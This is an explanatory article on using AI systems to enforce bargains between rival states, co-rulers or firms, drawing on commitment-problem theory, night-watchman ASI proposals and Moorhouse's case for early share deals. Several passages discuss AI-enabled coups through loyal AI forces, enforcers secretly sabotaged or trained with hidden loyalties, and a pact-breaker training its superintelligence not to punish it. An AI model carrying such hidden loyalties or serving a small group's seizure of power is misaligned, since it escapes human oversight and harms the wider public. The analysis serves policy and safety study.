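# Agreements enforced by AI between a few powerful actors

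## Why people who share power cannot rely on each other's promises

An AI-enforced agreement is a bargain between a few powerful parties in which artificial intelligence, rather than a court or government, would make each party keep its promises. The parties could be two states, the heads of several companies, or a few people who rule a country together. Proposed methods include programs whose behaviour the other side can check, computers that the parties control jointly, and AI agents that obey a treaty over their owner's orders. All of them address an old problem: people who hold power together often see that they would gain by sharing it and lose by fighting over it, but still cannot reach an agreement because each expects another to break it once doing so becomes advantageous.

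Political scientists call this a commitment problem. All the parties would gain from a deal, but they cannot make it because one of them would later profit from breaking it. They lack a credible commitment, which is a promise that others have good reason to expect the promiser to keep. In the AI version, each party is a principal, meaning a person, company or state that has joined the agreement and has an AI system acting on its behalf. A principal's fallback, which bargaining theorists call the disagreement point, is what it expects to get if the parties reach no agreement. A principal with a choice will not accept a deal worth less to it than its fallback.

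Ordinary people seldom face this problem in full because they have an enforcer. A client pays a builder in advance because a court can enforce the contract. An enforcer has three jobs: to observe what the parties do, to judge whether an act breaks the agreement, and to punish a breach heavily enough that cheating isn't worthwhile. An institution or tool may do only some of these jobs. A satellite that photographs missile silos helps with verification, which means checking whether a party (or a machine) is doing what the agreement says, but it doesn't punish violations. A tribunal without police can judge but do little else. Some agreements need no outside enforcer. Two traders who each want next year's business will deal honestly this year. Their agreement is self-enforcing, which means each party keeps it because breaking it would leave that party worse off.

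The most powerful political actors have no outside enforcer to hold them to their promises. States have no government above them. Co-rulers of a single state have no one above them either, and they prefer it that way, because an independent authority able to guarantee the agreed division of spoils would also check the powers they want to monopolise (Boix and Svolik 2009). Company heads are subject to courts and regulators unless one of them becomes too powerful for the law to restrain. *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), an essay by a professor of political economy, takes seriously the possibility that this could happen with AI developers whose systems could outthink regulators and outmanoeuvre competitors. In the extreme case, one actor would gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough power to impose its will on all the others and keep doing so.

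### Why rivals fight when a deal would pay both

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the standard account of how bargaining fails without an enforcer. Fearon began with the puzzle of why wars happen, given that war is costly and both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever division of territory or influence it would produce.

Suppose two parties can split $100 by agreement, or each pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. In general, if A would win with probability p, and the fight would cost the two sides cA and cB as fractions of the prize, both prefer any split that gives A a share between p − cA and p + cB to war. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Under fairly weak assumptions it always exists, so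 explaining a war requires showing why the parties did not agree on a split within it.

Fearon gave three possible reasons why states go to war instead of settling. The first is private information combined with a motive to bluff. Before the war of 1904, Japan knew far better than Russia how well the Japanese army would fight, but Russia had no reason to believe a mere announcement, and explaining the plan of attack would have spoiled it. The second is that some prizes cannot be divided, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy. The third is the commitment problem.

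Co-rulers often want the same single office, but Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that indivisible prizes are not a separate reason for war. Fearon had already doubted that they explain many wars. If A would win a war for the throne with probability p, the two sides could draw lots at the same odds and avoid the war. The obstacle is that the loser of the draw can still fight. Powell compares this to arbitration between firms, which is cheaper than a lawsuit but of little use if the losing firm can ignore the ruling.

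Fearon's simplest example of a commitment problem is two gunslingers with no sheriff. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Neither can credibly promise peace. The prospect of future dealings, which helps traders keep their promises, doesn't help here because the victim of a betrayal is no longer around to retaliate. The same problem can arise in the $100 example. If whoever strikes first wins four times in five, a surprise attack is worth $60 to either side, and no division of $100 gives both of them that much. Fearon did not think that many wars start quite this way. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the value of striking first, they did not reason like gunslingers. Fearon thought it more likely that first-strike advantages narrow the range of workable deals and so make other causes of war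 more dangerous. The example may fit individual rulers better than states, since a coup can remove a ruler permanently in one night, while a large state usually survives a lost battle.

The difference between missing information and missing commitment matters for any technical remedy, because better observation helps mainly with missing information. In Powell's example from the 1930s, Britain was at first unsure how much Hitler wanted, and made concessions. As it learned more, it became more willing to fight, because it concluded that Hitler was an adversary it would not satisfy. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's scheme to states racing towards artificial superintelligence, and considers commitment problems a greater danger than information problems.

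### When one side is about to grow stronger

Powell's main result is that several kinds of commitment problem share the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power.

Two parties, A and B, have an output of 100 to divide now and will have 1,000 to divide later. A fight in either period destroys 100 and gives the winner everything that remains, including all later output. B would win a fight now with probability 0.5, but that falls to 0.1 later because A is growing stronger.

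If B fights now, the winner takes 1,000 (the total of 1,100 less the 100 destroyed), so B's even chance of winning is worth 500. If B waits, A can hand over at most 100 now, which is the whole present output. The winner of a later fight would take 900, and B's one chance in ten of winning it would be worth 90, so A will offer B only 90 then. Waiting therefore brings B at most 190, so B fights now.

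| | A receives | B receives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B fights now (expected value) | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| B waits, nobody enforces a deal | 910 | 190 | 1,100 |
| Enforceable equal split | 550 | 550 | 1,100 |

An equal split would leave both better off than the fight. A may sincerely offer to pay B 100 today and 450 later. But A will later be able to save 360 by paying only 90, and B can see this from the start. The problem arises even if A has good character and B doesn't doubt its intentions. In Fearon's general account, the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, and not necessarily because it expects an attack. Fearon found some of this in Germany in 1914. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but everyone could see that a stronger Russia would have little reason to keep the promise.

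Powell states the condition exactly. Let M be what a party can secure for itself by fighting, t the present period, δ the weight the parties give to the next period relative to this one, and V the value of everything there is to divide. Bargaining breaks down when

δM_A(t+1) − M_A(t) > V − [M_A(t) + M_B(t)].

The left side is the growth in A's power, and the right side is the surplus that peace saves. With no discounting (δ = 1), A can secure 500 now and 810 later (0.9 × 900), a rise of 310, while the surplus is only 100, so the condition easily holds. Even if B could make the later offer and push A down to 810, waiting would bring B 290, well below 500. Peace fails because the shift in power is so large. If B's later chance had been 0.45, waiting would have been worth 505, and B would have kept the peace without any enforcer.

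A also loses by fighting, since it gets 500 instead of the 550 it would have had from the split, so it would gladly accept a limit on what it can do later if one were available. Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes give away part of its new strength instead, and he interprets the old European practice of "compensation", in which states that gained territory let their rivals gain some too, as an example of this. But this works only if strength can be transferred in suitable amounts, and a concession can make matters worse when it is itself a source of power. Finland refused Stalin a few small islands in 1939 partly because the Finns expected him to use them to press for more.

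An enforcer that works would remove B's reason to fight, but it would also hold A to the original bargain long after B has become weak, which A may come to resent. Both sides would accept any split that leaves each of them at least 500, and that range depends entirely on their chances in a fight on the day they sign. Enforcement could protect the weaker party or preserve a division that nobody would otherwise defend, depending on what the first division was and who had a part in it. It could also produce lock-in, where an arrangement is very likely to last for an extremely long time.

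Powell's mechanism also applies to actors other than states, as in models of coups and civil wars where one faction can seize its share by force today and doubts what it will get tomorrow. Powell also describes a separate way that the cost of keeping peace can lead to war. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would push the United States into war or into "some form of dictatorial government". If rivals must stay fully armed to keep a pact, the pact is expensive, and one of them may eventually decide that fighting would cost less.

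### How rulers have made promises believable

Autocrats in many times and places have nonetheless kept bargains with their followers. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson 2008) explains how this can happen without an outside authority to enforce the bargain. A would-be ruler needs captains to help him win a battle for power, so he promises to reward them afterwards. Once the battle is over, he is tempted to break his promise. Captains who foresee this will not fight for him, so a leader whom nothing can restrain has trouble raising an army.

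Myerson compares what happens after different kinds of leaders cheat a captain. An absolute leader deals with each captain separately, so the cheated captain leaves and the others never learn of it. A leader with a court gathers his captains in one place, so the rest find out when the cheated captain complains or just stops appearing. A weak court can then refuse to help the leader against the next challenger, while a strong one can bring him down at once.

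In Myerson's numerical example, power yields an income of 90 per period, and a challenger arrives every five periods on average. A leader with a strong court, which can depose him immediately if he cheats, ends up with 30 captains and pays them 75 of the 90. Keeping his word is then worth 100 to him in discounted future income, while cheating is worth nothing. If he had a weak court, his captains could only stand aside when the next challenger came. Cheating would give him the full 90 until then, which is worth 360, so his promise would not be believable against rivals of equal strength. The captains' power to remove a leader therefore makes him stronger. An absolute leader does worst, because he can recruit no captains once his rivals have more than about 12. Myerson proves that such a leader would always do better if he could bind himself to keep more supporters than his absolute position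 lets him promise to keep.

In Myerson's model, the court protects only its members, because the contract is between the leader and his active supporters and doesn't cover the general population. When Myerson replaces the single leader with an oligarchy that splits the income evenly, the oligarchs prefer a smaller group (18 in the example, compared with the monarch's 30), because each newcomer must get a full share.

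Milan Svolik's work on dictatorships adds secrecy to this problem. In a closed regime, allies cannot easily tell whether the dictator is secretly gaining power at their expense. Boix and Svolik (2013) argue in *The foundations of limited authoritarian government* that parties, legislatures and advisory councils help by letting allies monitor him. But power-sharing succeeds only when backed by a credible threat of rebellion, and without that threat the institutions become ineffective or collapse. In *Accessing the State*, Meng reaches the compatible conclusion that institutions constrain a dictator only when they give other members of the elite access to the state, which strengthens possible challengers.

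Paine finds that sharing power does not clearly solve the commitment problem, because a partner strong enough to punish a broken promise is also strong enough to attempt a takeover. His model includes what Svolik identified in 2012 as the two basic facts of authoritarian politics, weak promises and violence as the last resort. A ruler who gives his allies real means of enforcement may regret it, and he knows this when he decides how much to give.

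The best-known historical case is England after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced one king with another on new terms. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, made it the model of a credible government. Before 1688, as *The Enlightened Absolutists* summarises their account, the Crown often changed or violated the terms of its loans, so lenders charged more. Afterwards, major changes to taxes or loan terms required Parliament's assent. Parliament agreed to fund the state, and the Crown had new reason to believe that a king who defied Parliament could lose the throne. North and Weingast call the settlement self-enforcing because each side did better by keeping it than by breaking it. PolicyEd (2021) also stresses the role of a judiciary independent of the Crown. But judges had no army to enforce their rulings, so the settlement ultimately depended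 on Parliament's funding and the threat of removal.

*Constitutions and Commitment* takes its evidence of success from the capital markets, and some historians dispute that evidence. According to *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012), critics have argued that the most important reforms came gradually before 1688, and that neither interest rates on government debt nor the enforcement of property rights improved sharply afterwards. The article still credits constitutional reform, but not the same set of reforms as North and Weingast. The example of 1688 is therefore useful for showing how a ruler can be bound, but it is weaker evidence of how much that achieved.

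### What automation could take away

All of these supports depend on a ruler's need for other people. Captains can depose a leader because he has no other army, and Parliament could bargain with the Crown because the Crown needed its taxes. *AI-enabled coups*, the summary of a Forethought report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, points out that even dictators today rely on soldiers and civil servants. The full report, *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), describes how military and government leaders could replace their personnel with AI systems loyal to them alone, and would then no longer need human supporters for a coup. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) covers a version also open to company heads, in which a private group builds its own AI-controlled armed forces.

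The economic support could weaken in the same way. In its introduction to an interview with Tom Davidson of Forethought, 80,000 Hours links the spread of democracy to the Industrial Revolution, when nations came to need educated and empowered citizens to compete. It expects artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) to reverse the trend. A ruler whose machines produce the revenue needs lenders and taxpayers less, and so has less reason to keep promises to them. These are forecasts about systems that outperform top human experts at tasks such as weapons development and strategic planning, and they assume that the systems would obey one person. If the forecasts hold, Myerson's leader can cheat his captains and keep both his army and his income, even though the captains can still compare notes and complain.

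Two co-rulers who each command their own machines would still have some leverage over each other. Officers, officials and taxpayers would be in a weaker position than either ruler, because their leverage over past rulers came from being hard to replace. The co-rulers' relationship would come to resemble that of two states, in that they would depend little on each other and constantly watch who was pulling ahead. If AI capabilities grow quickly and unevenly, one of them could soon be in B's position in the example, with an even chance today and a poor one next year. That prospect motivates the proposal that AI systems themselves should act as the enforcer.

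## The case that AI could hold rivals to a bargain

Once AI speeds up economic and military growth, one great power may outgrow all the others and dominate them. But if nobody pulls ahead and nobody knows who would win, the rivals could all gain by giving up their means of force in return for guaranteed shares of what they would otherwise fight over. Rivals have had reason to make such a deal for as long as they have paid for armies, but the commitment problem has prevented it, because nobody could enforce the deal. Supporters of AI enforcement think AI could enforce it, though they call the idea speculative.

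The political scientist Graham Allison popularised the term "Thucydides trap" for the danger they hope to remove. It is named after the Greek historian who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on Spartan fear of a rising Athens. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists sixteen cases from the past five hundred years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, twelve of which ended in war. Other scholars have criticised the study, and sixteen cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but the trap works by the mechanism Powell described.

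### An enforcer with weapons and fixed rules

States have sometimes created an authority with the power to enforce rules on them, but the precedents are only partly encouraging. The American states federated and gave a new central government control of armed force, yet they fought a civil war about seventy years after adopting their constitution. The members of the European Union gave up part of their sovereignty in exchange for rules that also bind their partners, but they kept their own armies. Rival great powers have never had an institution that they would all trust with enough force to bind them.

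An AI system might serve as the enforcer. The parties would give it weapons and a set of rules, with strong guarantees that it would follow those rules indefinitely. No human institution can offer such guarantees, because its commanders may want power for themselves and their successors may have different aims. One AI could also do all three of an enforcer's jobs. It could outlive a murdered co-ruler and punish the killer, a protection that states need less.

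The AI systems on each side would then have to be able to construct the deal, and the leaders would have to trust them enough to accept it. Leaders would not need to follow the details. The AI would not necessarily have to be superhuman, since a very large number of systems with human-level ability and exceptionally good character might be enough if the alternative were dire.

Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* describes what such an enforcer might do on Earth. (ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.) Neyman imagines it as the centrepiece of a treaty between the United States and China, and assumes that developers can already build AI that reliably does what they intend. The two powers would first agree on a written statement of the system's duties, then open the training process to each other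 so that each could check that the system had learned the agreed rules and had no hidden loyalty to the other side.

The night watchman would stop invasions and large bioterror attacks, and leave ordinary crime to states. It would warn an invader first, and if the warning failed, it would destroy the invader's weapons without injuring people. It would also prevent anyone from building an AI strong enough to defeat it, unless that AI shared its aims. The major powers could change its duties or retire it only by consensus. Neyman accepts that the powers might have to grant each other ugly exceptions to reach agreement, such as one that permits a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

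One reader of Neyman's post doubted that AI would add much, since states could already agree to attack any of them that breaks a rule with nuclear weapons. The reader thought states make few such commitments because they don't know what they want to commit to. But the nuclear threat is probably a poor substitute for AI enforcement, because few would believe that a government would start a nuclear war over a minor breach when the war would ruin that government too. An AI with proportionate means and fixed rules could respond to small violations, though states would still have difficulty knowing what to commit to.

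### What could stop the parties from agreeing

Supporters argue that even if a government forbade its AI systems to bargain with foreign ones, leaders who wanted a deal could negotiate in person or use a different AI. To rule out deals permanently, a country would have to bind its own future leaders, which would require the same commitment technology.

Rivals with conflicting goals can still both prefer a deal to war. Suppose two rulers, A and B, want incompatible things for one country, and neither sees any value in a compromise. Ruling the country intact is worth 100 to each, and losing is worth nothing. A would win a war with probability 0.7, and the war would destroy a fifth of the country's value. War is then worth 56 to A (0.7 × 80) and 24 to B (0.3 × 80). A lottery that gives A a 70% chance of ruling the undamaged country is worth 70 to A and 30 to B, so both prefer it. They would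 both prefer any lottery that gave A between a 56% and a 76% chance. A cautious ruler has no special reason to choose war over the lottery, because war is also a gamble and its prize is worth less. Powell objected to drawing lots because the loser can still fight, but an enforcer would take that option away.

The exception is a party that values its rival's losses for their own sake, since it sees some of war's destruction as a benefit. If each ruler in the example subtracts half of the other's expected gain from his own, the range of lotteries that both prefer to war shrinks from twenty percentage points to about seven. If each subtracts all of it, the range vanishes. Supporters consider such preferences contrived. That seems fair for most states, which seldom accept heavy losses just to see a rival suffer. But individual rulers who hate each other are easier to find, and even partial spite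 makes a deal harder to reach.

Verification is a harder problem, because inspecting a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, does not by itself show how it will act. If two sides train an enforcer together, one may secretly sabotage it, and the tools they use to check it need checking too. Supporters answer that verification need not be perfect, and that AI systems could provide more of it than humans can, for instance by jointly training a successor or holding its weights in joint custody. Large deceptions are also hard to hide, and people have managed tolerably well with courts and treaties without being able to inspect each other's minds.

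How much doubt a party can accept depends on how much it stands to gain from the bargain. In the earlier example of two sides that could split $100 evenly or fight over it, peace is worth $50 to each and fighting $30. Either side would therefore accept up to a 40% chance that its rival had rigged the enforcer to leave it with nothing. In the example of a rising A and a declining B, an equal split gives B 550 and fighting at once gives it 500, so even a 10% chance of being left with nothing is too much for B. The verification needed could therefore be quite loose where war would ruin everybody, but would have to be strict where the weaker side still has a good chance of winning.

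Leaders may also refuse to hand their weapons to a machine. Supporters expect this reluctance to fade as armies and economies come to run on AI. By then, leaders would already trust AI systems with critical functions, and those same systems would negotiate the deal and explain why it was better than the alternative. Some of them might later enforce it. Leaders could accept the deal without trusting the systems completely, as long as they preferred it to a pre-emptive war or to being hopelessly outgunned within months.

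A leader may trust his own AI because it obeys him, but the enforcer must be able to refuse him, and this reply does not account for that difference. Readers of Neyman doubted that any major nation would give up the option of invading as a last resort, and one observed that powerful parties have rarely deferred to impartial judges even when they could have found suitable people. Fear of the alternative may overcome this reluctance, but it would have to be strong on both sides at once, and a side that expects to win has less to fear.

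### Why small agreements might grow

The parties might begin with a pact on one type of weapon and add others. Supporters expect that they would then settle most matters permanently, perhaps very fast by human standards. If a division exists that everyone can accept, each party would rather rule out force permanently than leave the balance open to a later challenge. A partial pact would also leave them spending resources on whatever rivalry it doesn't cover, and once they trust an enforcer with one task, extending its remit would be easier than building a new one. Supporters are less sure how far the process would go. Parties that valued an open future could leave culture and ideas outside the settlement, while others might want to settle those too.

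The order in which the parties sign agreements matters more than this account suggests. B's bargaining power is its ability to fight now. Suppose A and B first sign a modest enforced pact that bans war in the present period but leaves the later division unsettled. B has then given up its only threat and can expect at most 190, where a comprehensive deal would have given it 500 or more. A no longer has a reason to offer that deal. Small agreements can therefore grow into a general settlement and still leave the declining side worse off than a comprehensive deal would have, unless the first agreement already protects that side's later share.

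A commenter on Neyman's post argued that if an enforcer bans war, which is the last resort when diplomacy fails today, much depends on what each party can fall back on instead. On Earth, the fallback might be present property rights. But nobody owns the resources of space, and a power that disliked the fallback proposed there might object to the enforcer itself. The parties might then have to start by answering questions that Neyman hopes to leave to a wiser generation.

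### Whether war would come first

Supporters accept that faster change makes commitment problems worse, but they argue that it also raises the stakes, which pushes everyone to negotiate. When one actor nears a decisive strategic advantage, they argue, the others have reason to bargain or threaten while they still can. The most serious objection is that higher stakes could instead lead to war before any deal exists, because actors who cannot be sure of winning may find the risk of losing everything intolerable.

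*AI takeoff and nuclear war* gives the example of a state that attacks a rival about to build a superweapon because it cannot trust the rival's promise not to use the weapon. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that destabilising advances in AI could make great-power conflict more likely. According to Delaney's summary in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, they forecast that states will use cyberattacks on a rival's data centres, or even physical strikes on its computing and energy infrastructure, to stop the rival from building superintelligence alone.

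In the reply, "higher stakes" could mean a larger prize or a more destructive war, and the two have different effects in the example of A and B. If the later output is 10,000 instead of 1,000, and war still destroys only 100, fighting now is worth 5,000 to B and waiting is worth at most 1,090, so B attacks and has more to gain from doing so than before. If the later output stays at 1,000 but war destroys 900, fighting now is worth only 100 to B, while waiting can bring it 110, so B keeps the peace even with no enforcer. Fear of a ruinous war therefore pushes rivals towards a settlement, but a larger prize alone does not. Advanced AI might enlarge the prize and make war more destructive, and might also bring weapons that let one side win with few losses.

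The reply also has a timing problem, because pressure to negotiate does not give the parties a way to enforce a deal. Suppose, with the original numbers, that a perfect AI enforcer arrives only in the later period. By then A would be strong enough to limit B to 290 in total, so B would still do better to attack now. The enforcer has to be ready before power shifts, or B must at least be confident that A will not be able to escape today's terms. Supporters concede that constructing deals, verifying them and building trust could all be slow, and that one actor may gain a decisive advantage in the meantime. The objection therefore stands, because they give no strong reason to expect that AI will improve enforcement before it upsets the balance of power.

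For the period before an enforcer exists, *Tom Davidson's Shortform* advises middle powers to keep as much economic and military leverage as they can while AI advances, and to use it to ensure that superintelligence will refuse to help the United States or China disempower them. This bargain is much narrower than a general peace, but it has the advantage that the weaker parties would strike it while they still had something to offer.

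*Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) addresses the enormous gain a party could make by breaking a pact and building superintelligence first. It proposes that the parties publicly declare in advance that the penalty for such a breach should be more than proportionate to the advantage gained. The declaration would need no new machinery, and it would give any future superintelligence a record of what people had wanted it to do about the breach that created it. The weak point is that the party that broke the pact would also train the system, and would try to train it not to treat punishing its maker as a duty.

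### Monitors for settlements in space

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Its supplement on space briefly suggests that every probe sent to settle another star might carry an AI that stops the colony from seizing what belongs to others. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops this into a proposal. The name, like Neyman's, comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that only enforces contracts, protects property and defends its people against attack.

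Distance makes the commitment problem worse in space. If an aggressor conquered an inhabited galaxy, its neighbours might need millions of years to find out and prepare to respond, and each would rather leave that to others. The threat of punishment would therefore deter nobody. Even if defence were so much easier than attack that settlements had little to fear from invasion, Forethought says a single settlement could still harm the rest by starting a wasteful race to grab resources, creating suffering on an astronomical scale, or triggering a physical catastrophe that spreads at the speed of light. Such a catastrophe may be impossible. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25% chance that anyone could ever deliberately cause one type, vacuum decay.

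Each nightwatchman would hold a decisive strategic advantage within its own star system. To keep that advantage, it would monitor industrial build-up, perhaps in every large facility, and any attempt to create a new superintelligence. It would audit the use of computing power and other resources for signs of forbidden activity. It could stop a probe from leaving unless the probe carried a copy of the nightwatchman and obeyed the rules against racing, and it could prevent anyone in the system from breaking the common code. It might also collect taxes for public goods, but the inhabitants would otherwise govern themselves.

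Nightwatchmen could also enforce voluntary contracts, the use that most resembles bargains between rivals on Earth. Suppose someone on Earth and someone in the Andromeda galaxy each agree to spend resources on what the other values. If the partner in Andromeda cheats, the one on Earth will not find out for two million years and will keep spending resources until then. The threat to stop cooperating, which keeps ordinary traders honest, is a weak deterrent with such a long delay. A trusted monitor at each end could check that both partners were keeping the agreement and compel either one to keep it.

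Forethought wants the system to be so reliable that the expected number of failures, across all civilisations and the whole future, is well below one. With a billion galaxies of a million settled stars each, the chance of failure at any one star would have to be far below one in a quadrillion. Forethought accepts that nobody can build such a system today, but hopes that backups, error correction and mathematically verified software will eventually make it possible. The nightwatchmen would also have to be sent before any fast and capable colony, because one sent later might never catch up with the colony, or might arrive to find it too strong. Slow probes that cannot copy themselves are harmless, so they could leave earlier.

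Forethought concedes that launching the nightwatchmen would be a lock-in event. A code that is too broad or too hard to change could block moral progress, while one that is too narrow or too easy to change would let dangerous actors evade it. People could vote to send out new rules, but the most distant settlements will stop receiving messages as the universe expands. Some of the prohibitions are also hard to write. According to a commenter on *AI 2040*, the space supplement acknowledges that even defining torture and slavery precisely might take an advanced AI considerable thought. A reader of *A nightwatchman on every probe* suggested raising each person's resources tenfold at a time within the solar system and studying what went wrong at each step, so that people would learn which failures to guard against before the distances became too great.

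Identical nightwatchmen could all share one fatal bug. Using different designs would reduce that danger but raise the chance that at least one was defective. Some people would also find the surveillance incompatible with freedom or privacy, however narrow its purpose. The nightwatchmen might switch themselves off once the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect each other, but nothing would then prevent astronomical suffering within a single galaxy. Forethought would not trust any current government with such powers, and would probably oppose its own plan without strong guarantees that a nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code.

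## The case for agreeing on shares before anyone knows who will win

An enforcer can only hold rivals to terms they have already agreed on. Fin Moorhouse argues in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) that some valuable deals cannot wait, because they depend on nobody knowing how things will turn out. For example, a householder and an insurer can both gain from a policy against lightning damage, but only if they agree on it before lightning strikes. This argument counts against the common view that terms likely to last a very long time should wait until everyone has had time to learn and reflect.

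Moorhouse is most interested in a deal between great powers, such as the United States and China, made before or early in an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI speeds up its own development and progress becomes extremely fast). Either power might come out with a decisive strategic advantage. As long as neither knows which one will, both may prefer a guaranteed share of future resources to a chance of getting nearly everything. Moorhouse thinks the same reasoning could apply to companies, coalitions and individuals.

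### What the gamble is worth

In Moorhouse's example, each power has 10 units of resources today and a 50% chance of winning the race. The winner will control 10,000 units and the loser will fall to 1. Alternatively, they can agree now to take 5,000 each.

On average, the race brings each power 5,000.5 units, barely more than the 5,000 from the deal. The deal is better only because both powers dislike risk. Moorhouse assumes that each power values every tenfold increase equally, so going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much to it as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The utility of r units can then be written as log₁₀(r), which gives 10,000 units a utility of 4 and a single unit a utility of 0. An even chance of each has an average utility of 2, the same as the utility of 100 units. Each power should therefore be indifferent between the race and a guaranteed 100 units, and the even split offers it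 fifty times as much.

In Fearon's and Powell's models, the parties gain from a deal because fighting destroys part of the prize. Moorhouse's race destroys nothing, so they gain only because a deal removes risk. The prospect of a destructive war would give them a further reason to agree.

Let p be one power's chance of winning. The race has an average utility of 4p for that power, so it is worth the same as a guaranteed 10^(4p) units. For its rival, the race is worth 10^(4(1−p)) units. Half the total, 5,000 units, has a utility of about 3.7. A power will therefore accept half if 4p is at most 3.7, which limits its chance of winning to about 92%. The same limit applies to its rival, so an even split suits both only if p is between about 8% and 92%. Outside that range, they could still agree on an unequal split. A power with a 99% chance of winning would demand at least 91% of the total.

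### Why waiting reduces the gain

Moorhouse measures the gain from a deal as the resources left over once each side has received the minimum it would accept:

S(p) = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1−p)).

When both sides are equally likely to win, each needs only 100 units, which leaves a surplus of 9,800. The surplus falls to 6,016 units when one side has a 90% chance of winning, and to 879 when it has a 99% chance.

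The odds will change, but neither side can predict the direction. If both expected America's chance of winning to rise from 50% to 60% next year, they would already put it at 60%. Suppose it is 50% today and news next year will move it to either 90% or 10%. The surplus will then fall from 9,800 to 6,016 in either case.

Waiting also lowers the expected surplus when one side is already ahead, even though the odds might move back towards even. Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of winning today, which gives a surplus of 8,409, and next year its chance will be either 65% or 95%, with equal probability. The surplus would be 9,577 at 65% and 3,689 at 95%, an average of 6,633. The graph of S(p) bends downwards everywhere, so a move towards certainty always lowers the surplus by more than an equal move in the other direction would raise it.

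The leader might still want to wait if it expects better terms later. If the two sides always share the surplus equally, the leader would receive 5,789 units today, but it values the prospect of next year's deal as much as a guaranteed 6,503. The trailing side would receive 4,211 today and values the prospect of next year's deal at 2,981. The trailing side could therefore offer the leader 6,700 today and keep 3,300, leaving both better off than if they waited. Moorhouse concludes that both sides should want to settle as early as they can, whatever the odds.

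### Risk aversion

The figure of 100 units depends heavily on the assumption that utility is logarithmic. With a milder dislike of risk, such as utility equal to the square root of resources, the same race is worth about 2,550 units to each side. The even split is then worth only about twice as much as the race, and both sides prefer it only when each side's chance of winning is between about 30% and 70%.

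If both powers value resources linearly, so that the last unit matters as much as the first, no split would satisfy both. Together they would demand 10,001 units, and there are only 10,000 to share. They would need some other reason to settle, such as the losses a war would cause.

If only one of them is linear, a deal is possible, but the cautious side gets the smaller share. At even odds, the linear power needs slightly more than 5,000 units to agree, while the cautious one will accept anything above 100. If they split the surplus equally, the linear power gets about 7,450 and the cautious one about 2,550. Moorhouse describes a similar trade between two people who don't know how rich society will become. Annie is indifferent to risk, Bob has logarithmic utility, and each will have either 100 units or 10, with equal probability. Bob agrees to give Annie 30 units if they turn out rich, and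 Annie agrees to give Bob 8 if they don't. In return for insuring Bob, Annie raises her average from 55 to 66, while Bob's position improves from the equivalent of a guaranteed 31.6 units to 35.5.

Whether real rulers are cautious in this way depends on what they want. A ruler who mainly wants safety and luxury could have nearly all of it with a tiny share of future resources. One who wants to spread a faith or an ideology as far as possible may value resources almost linearly. Moorhouse expects impartial moral aims to be closer to linear than selfish ones, so the more idealistic party might be harder to insure. A co-ruler who may be killed if he loses should also find the gamble less attractive.

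### Whether the winner would take everything

The example also assumes that losing leaves a power with almost nothing. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon argues that advanced AI is unlikely to let a state conquer a rival that has nuclear weapons. The state would have to destroy all of the rival's weapons at once, which involves thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can test together in advance, or else build a nearly perfect defence. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop the rival from smuggling bombs into its cities. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

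Fearon's argument is strong about territory. It is less reassuring about new wealth, because a state can be safe from invasion and still have a very small share of the world's resources, as North Korea does. It also doesn't help co-rulers of one state, who rarely have separate nuclear arsenals, so Moorhouse's stark assumption may fit them better than it fits the great powers for which Moorhouse designed the example.

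Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, modelled how far a leading economy might pull away from a follower after an early lead in AI lasting three months to two years. The economies converged in about a fifth of the simulations. In 39% to 62% of them, depending on the length of the lead and how fast capital could move, the leader had at least a hundred times the follower's income after twenty years. In the rest, the leader pulled away slowly and was on average about 30% richer by then. The simulations show that the same basic forces can produce anything from parity to near-total dominance. The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows the true values of the model's settings and Sytsma drew them from very wide ranges.

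The next table keeps the total at 10,000 units and the utility logarithmic, but varies what the loser would keep.

| Result of the race | Guaranteed units the race is worth to each side at even odds | Odds at which an even split suits both |
|---|---|---|
| Winner has 10,000, loser has 1 | 100 | 8% to 92% |
| Winner has 100 times as much as the loser | 990 | 15% to 85% |
| Loser keeps a tenth of the total | 3,000 | 27% to 73% |
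| Winner has 30% more than the loser | 4,957 | 47% to 53% |

The case for an early deal is still fairly strong if the winner would end up with a hundred times as much as the loser. If the loser could expect to keep nearly half without a deal, it would have very little to insure against, and slightly better odds would be enough to make the leader refuse an even split.

### What the parties know

Moorhouse assumes that both sides agree on the odds, but rivals are often too confident. With logarithmic utility, they can be quite overconfident and still reach a deal. If each side believes it has a 90% chance of winning, each wants at least 3,981 units and will still accept half. If each believes it has a 95% chance, each wants at least 6,310 and no deal is possible. If only one side is that confident, a deal is still possible, but that side will insist on at least 6,310 units.

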